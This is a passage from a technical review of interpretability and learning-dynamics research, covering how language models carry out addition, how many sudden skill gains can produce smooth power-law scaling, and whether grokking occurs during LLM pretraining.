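About 200 neurons in each of 16 layers were enough to reproduce most of Llama3-8B's performance on each operation. An automatic procedure matched 91% of these neurons to at least one rule that a person could describe. Switching off all the neurons for one rule reduced accuracy from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on problems where the rule applied, and by less on other problems. When Nikankin and colleagues instead chose neurons by all the rules that applied to a given problem, switching off 25 per layer brought Pythia-6.9B's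 accuracy close to zero.

These experiments are good evidence that the neurons matter, but people compiled the list of rules by looking for patterns they could recognise. A neuron also counted as following a rule if its activity overlapped with the rule's predictions by more than 60%, so a different description could also fit the same neuron.

The two accounts overlap more than their titles suggest. A neuron that responds to even numbers applies a heuristic, but its response also follows a wave that repeats every two numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted waves to the inputs of GPT-J's most important neurons, and the fitted values preserved about 75% of the performance obtained with the real ones. The same neurons may therefore be both reading a helix and applying heuristics. Nikankin and colleagues accept that the waves matter but consider them only part of the mechanism. The remaining disagreement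 is about whether the neurons' contributions add up to one general method.

Work from 2026 has not settled this question, but it has weakened one kind of evidence for the waves. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10 without using a model, just by counting how often each number appears in ordinary text. These waves probably arise because people write round numbers more often. An LSTM trained on the same text as a transformer had a stronger period-10 wave in its embeddings, but a simple classifier could predict a number's last digit from them no better than chance. On the transformer's embeddings, the classifier scored 85 on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

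A wave in the embeddings is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned anything useful about remainders. This criticism doesn't undermine the main result of the earlier GPT-2-XL study, which Fu and Zhou had both worked on, because that study removed waves and measured how much worse the model performed.

Longer numbers may require a different method. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-4B add three ten-digit numbers. The model writes the answer one digit at a time from the left, so it must work out each carry before writing the digits that produce it. The researchers propose that the model estimates the carry as a continuous quantity and then rounds it down.

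In 148 + 275 + 379, the units add up to 22 and the tens to 18, so the amount carried into the hundreds is 1.8 + 0.22 = 2.02, which rounds down to 2 and gives the answer 802. If a small internal error turns 2.02 into 1.98, the carry becomes 1 and the model writes 7 instead of 8 in the hundreds place. This would explain why language models often get a digit wrong by exactly one. Wen, Zhu and colleagues found that the model's internal vectors changed smoothly with the unrounded carry, and that errors clustered where it was close to a whole number.

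Their model handles digits separately, whereas the helix and heuristics studies used numbers that fit into a single token. The results therefore don't favour either account, and a language model may well use different methods for short and long numbers. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that Llama uses base-10 addition even for cyclic concepts, instead of adding modulo the length of the cycle as small networks do.

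### Many sudden gains under a smooth curve

A network learning sparse parity performs near chance for a long time and then quickly learns the task. The average loss of language models, by contrast, falls smoothly as they get larger or train longer. It roughly follows a power law, in which each doubling of model size cuts the reducible part of the loss by the same proportion.

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* how many sudden gains can add up to a smooth curve. This can happen when a model has to learn many separate skills, each of which it either has or lacks, and some skills are needed much more often than others.

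The test task combines 500 sparse parities. Each input has 100 random bits, and each parity depends on its own set of three of them. Another 500 bits, in one-hot encoding, specify which parity the network must compute. The kth most common parity has a frequency proportional to 1/kᵅ⁺¹, where α determines how quickly the frequencies fall.

A calculation with α = 1 shows where the power law comes from. The frequencies of the parities are then proportional to 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. With infinitely many parities, the first makes up 61% of all examples, the second 15% and the third 7%. Suppose the loss is 1 bit on an unlearned parity, as it would be for guessing a coin flip, and zero on a learned one. The average loss in bits is then the share of examples that belong to unlearned parities. Suppose also that the training time for each parity is inversely proportional to its frequency, and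 that the first takes 100 steps.

| Parities learned | Average loss | Training steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.392 | 100 |
| 2 | 0.240 | 400 |
| 4 | 0.135 | 1,600 |
| 8 | 0.071 | 6,400 |
| 16 | 0.037 | 25,600 |

Each time the number of learned parities doubles, the loss falls by nearly half. In general, the loss is roughly proportional to n⁻ᵅ after n parities, and to S^(−α/(α+1)) after S steps. Learning the first parity lowers the average loss by 0.61 bits, but learning the sixteenth lowers it by only about 0.002, so the individual gains become too small to notice.

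Michaud and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer on the 500 parities, using α = 0.4. The loss on each parity stayed flat and then dropped, at different times for different parities, while the average loss fell roughly as a power law. Larger networks and networks trained on more data learned more parities, approximately in order of frequency.

The exact exponents are less reliable. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that they depend on Adam's settings, which the original model does not include. With the best settings, the exponents tended to fall between the original model's predictions and those of an alternative, the Domino model, in which learning one skill can trigger learning of the next.

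Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) argue in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* that the time it takes to learn a skill depends on its difficulty divided by its frequency, and that earlier skills can make later ones easier. Among 64 parities of equal difficulty, the more common ones were generally learned first (a rank correlation of −0.80 between frequency and learning time). The drop in average loss was 22.6 times as wide as the drop for a typical single parity.

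Other tasks combined two parities, so the network had to learn both to solve one. On one of these tasks, the loss fell to half a bit when the network learned the first parity, stayed there, and fell again when it learned the second. In another experiment, the network could solve some tasks by using the answer to a simpler one. It learned the simpler one first when the two kinds appeared about equally often. But when the harder kind appeared five times as often, it mostly learned the harder kind first, apparently without using the simpler answer.

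### Do language models also learn in jumps?

Michaud and colleagues looked for the same pattern in the Pythia models, a family of language models trained on the same text. Average loss followed a power law across the six smallest models, but the seventh and largest didn't fit it. The loss on some tokens dropped sharply at one model size, but on most tokens it fell at several sizes.

The theory can explain gradual improvement by assuming that predicting a token requires several skills, but this assumption makes the theory hard to test, because almost any curve fits if sudden drops count as one skill and gradual ones as several. The experiments also included only one training run at each size, so some of the sharp drops may have been noise.

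They then tried to find the skills directly. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted confidently and correctly, and grouped them by the similarity of their loss gradients. Many groups made sense, such as one for continuing a sequence of numbers. The theory predicted that group size would fall with rank as a power law with an exponent of −1.08, and the measured exponent was −1.24. The difference is within the estimated uncertainty of at least 0.2, but that uncertainty is so large that the result would also fit a loss curve about five times as steep as the one observed.

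Other studies give firmer support to the narrower claim that a language model can make hidden progress before its performance jumps. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes two examples. In one, attention patterns that follow sentence structure appeared during a sharp drop in training loss, before accuracy on a grammar test improved. In the other, circuits for recalling facts formed during a plateau, and performance then rose quickly. Minniti and colleagues also cite a 2026 study in which splitting a language model's loss by type of example revealed sudden gains that the average loss had hidden.

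Language models don't seem to learn arithmetic suddenly. Nikankin and colleagues examined Pythia-6.9B at intervals from step 23,000 to step 143,000 and found that its partial rules accumulated gradually. Fu and colleagues found that the useful waves in a transformer's embeddings strengthened smoothly throughout training. Language models do learn some things suddenly, but it remains unproven that everything they learn comes in discrete units. Michaud and colleagues, who assume this, say it is probably their riskiest assumption.

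### Grokking when most text appears only once

Grokking is easy to recognise when the training and test examples come from the same table. Language models train on a huge collection of text, most of it about once, and researchers then test them on quite different tasks. Researchers must first decide what counts as fitting the training data before they can look for grokking in these models.

Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, studied ten versions of OLMoE, a language model with 7 billion parameters, saved at different points in pretraining (the initial training on general text). They counted a training text as memorised once the loss on it was low and stayed close to its final value. To measure generalisation, they gave each version a little extra training in following instructions and tested it on mathematics, code, common sense and college chemistry. They defined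 grokking as a rise in test performance that starts long after the loss on related training text has levelled off.

The study found what it calls local grokking, but no moment when the whole model switched from memorising to generalising. For groups of training texts paired with similar test questions, accuracy on the questions rose some time after the loss on the texts had settled. The delay was longer for texts that the model took longer to fit.

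A text can count as "memorised" here before the model has trained on it, because what the model learned from other texts can already give it a low loss. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and note that earlier studies might have called it generalisation. Some of the delay may therefore be between generalising to similar text and generalising to test questions, which is harder.

The sudden rise also comes partly from how Li and colleagues grouped the test questions. They grouped them by when the model began to get them consistently right, so accuracy within each group had to rise around that time. The sharpness of the curves is therefore uninformative, though the delays between text and questions could still be informative.

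They also propose a way to follow generalisation without a test. OLMoE sends each token through a few of its many "experts", and after the loss on a text had settled, similar texts began to take more similar routes. The similarity of these routes correlated with test accuracy at 0.92 or more in absolute value, much more consistently than the training loss did. But the correlations were calculated from at most ten saved versions of the model, all from the period when accuracy was already rising. Any two quantities that change steadily over the same period will correlate strongly, whether or not one affects the other.

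In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) also argue that the extra instruction training makes it unclear whether the gains came from pretraining alone, and that the definition lacks a proper split between training and test examples. They tried to use grammar to create such a split.

Their test consists of pairs of slightly different sentences, only one of which is grammatical. For example, a model should assign a higher probability to "the dogs bark" than to "the dogs barks". For each pair, they picked out the short phrase that determines which sentence is grammatical. They counted the pair as exposed if either version of that phrase appeared word for word in the training text, and as unexposed otherwise.

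They trained models with 35, 60 and 130 million parameters for 2,000 steps. For five grammatical patterns, the 60-million-parameter model reached 80% accuracy earlier on exposed pairs than on unexposed pairs. To check that this wasn't an accident of how the pairs were divided, they split each set at random 1,000 times. For each of the five patterns, the real delay was significantly longer than the delays from the random splits in at least two of three training runs. A sixth eligible pattern showed no delay, and they left it out of the main analysis.

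This is a better match for the original definition, but it still doesn't isolate memorisation. Phrases that appear in the training text probably contain more common words, which a model learns sooner, so easier vocabulary could account for some of the delay. Splitting the pairs at random doesn't control for that. A pair also counts as exposed if its phrase appears at any point in the 2,000 steps, even after the model has passed 80%.

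Li and colleagues also cite earlier work by Ang Lv and colleagues, who reported a grokking-like pattern as a 162-million-parameter model learned to copy text. None of these studies shows a language model fitting its training data almost perfectly while staying at chance on new examples of the same task, as networks do on modular addition.

### Why the comparison has limits

A modular addition table follows one rule and contains no errors, so it is clear when a network has fitted it. It is harder to tell when a language model has fitted its text, because even an excellent model can't predict every next word, and models learn different skills at different times. An average over all skills can hide both delays and sudden gains in individual ones, so grokking in one skill could go unnoticed unless someone had prepared a test for it in advance.

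Repetition probably makes an even larger difference. Fu and colleagues trained transformers of the same design, with about 300 million parameters, on two kinds of data. On 10 billion tokens of ordinary text, the useful number waves emerged smoothly. On a table of about 500,000 sums, repeated roughly 1,000 times, one of two networks trained with AdamW grokked and the other never generalised. The tasks also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of repetition, but it does show that grokking isn't just a result of using a small network.

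The theory that Varma and colleagues proposed for small networks also implies that grokking is less likely in pretraining. If memorising requires larger weights with every new example, it offers little benefit to a model that sees mostly fresh text. Sparse parity with fresh examples may therefore be a better small-scale model of pretraining than a repeated addition table, because its plateau doesn't depend on memorisation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that grokking experiments also differ from large-scale pretraining in weight decay and data set size, and that nobody has yet shown that their numerical results carry over.

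Finally, the small networks start from random weights, while a language model that learns a new task already has useful features. When Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2-XL on addition from scratch, it reached only 94.4% accuracy, had no short waves and was often off by one. The much smaller GPT-2-small reached 54% from scratch, but 100% with all five seeds when they gave it frozen number embeddings from a pretrained model.

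Whether a network develops such features from arithmetic alone depends on how the numbers are split into tokens. Fu and colleagues trained transformers on sums up to 999, where each number is a single token and the sums don't wrap around. The waves varied from run to run and didn't help to identify remainders. When numbers of up to nine digits are split into three-digit tokens, each output token is a sum modulo 1,000, apart from the carry. Networks trained on these numbers with either AdamW or Muon learned to represent remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly. The numbers in the GPT-2-XL experiment also fitted into single tokens, which probably explains why the network trained from scratch had no short waves.

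A network trained from scratch must learn both how to represent numbers and how to combine them. A pretrained language model may already have a good representation, so a small network's failure on an arithmetic task is weak evidence that a language model would fail too.
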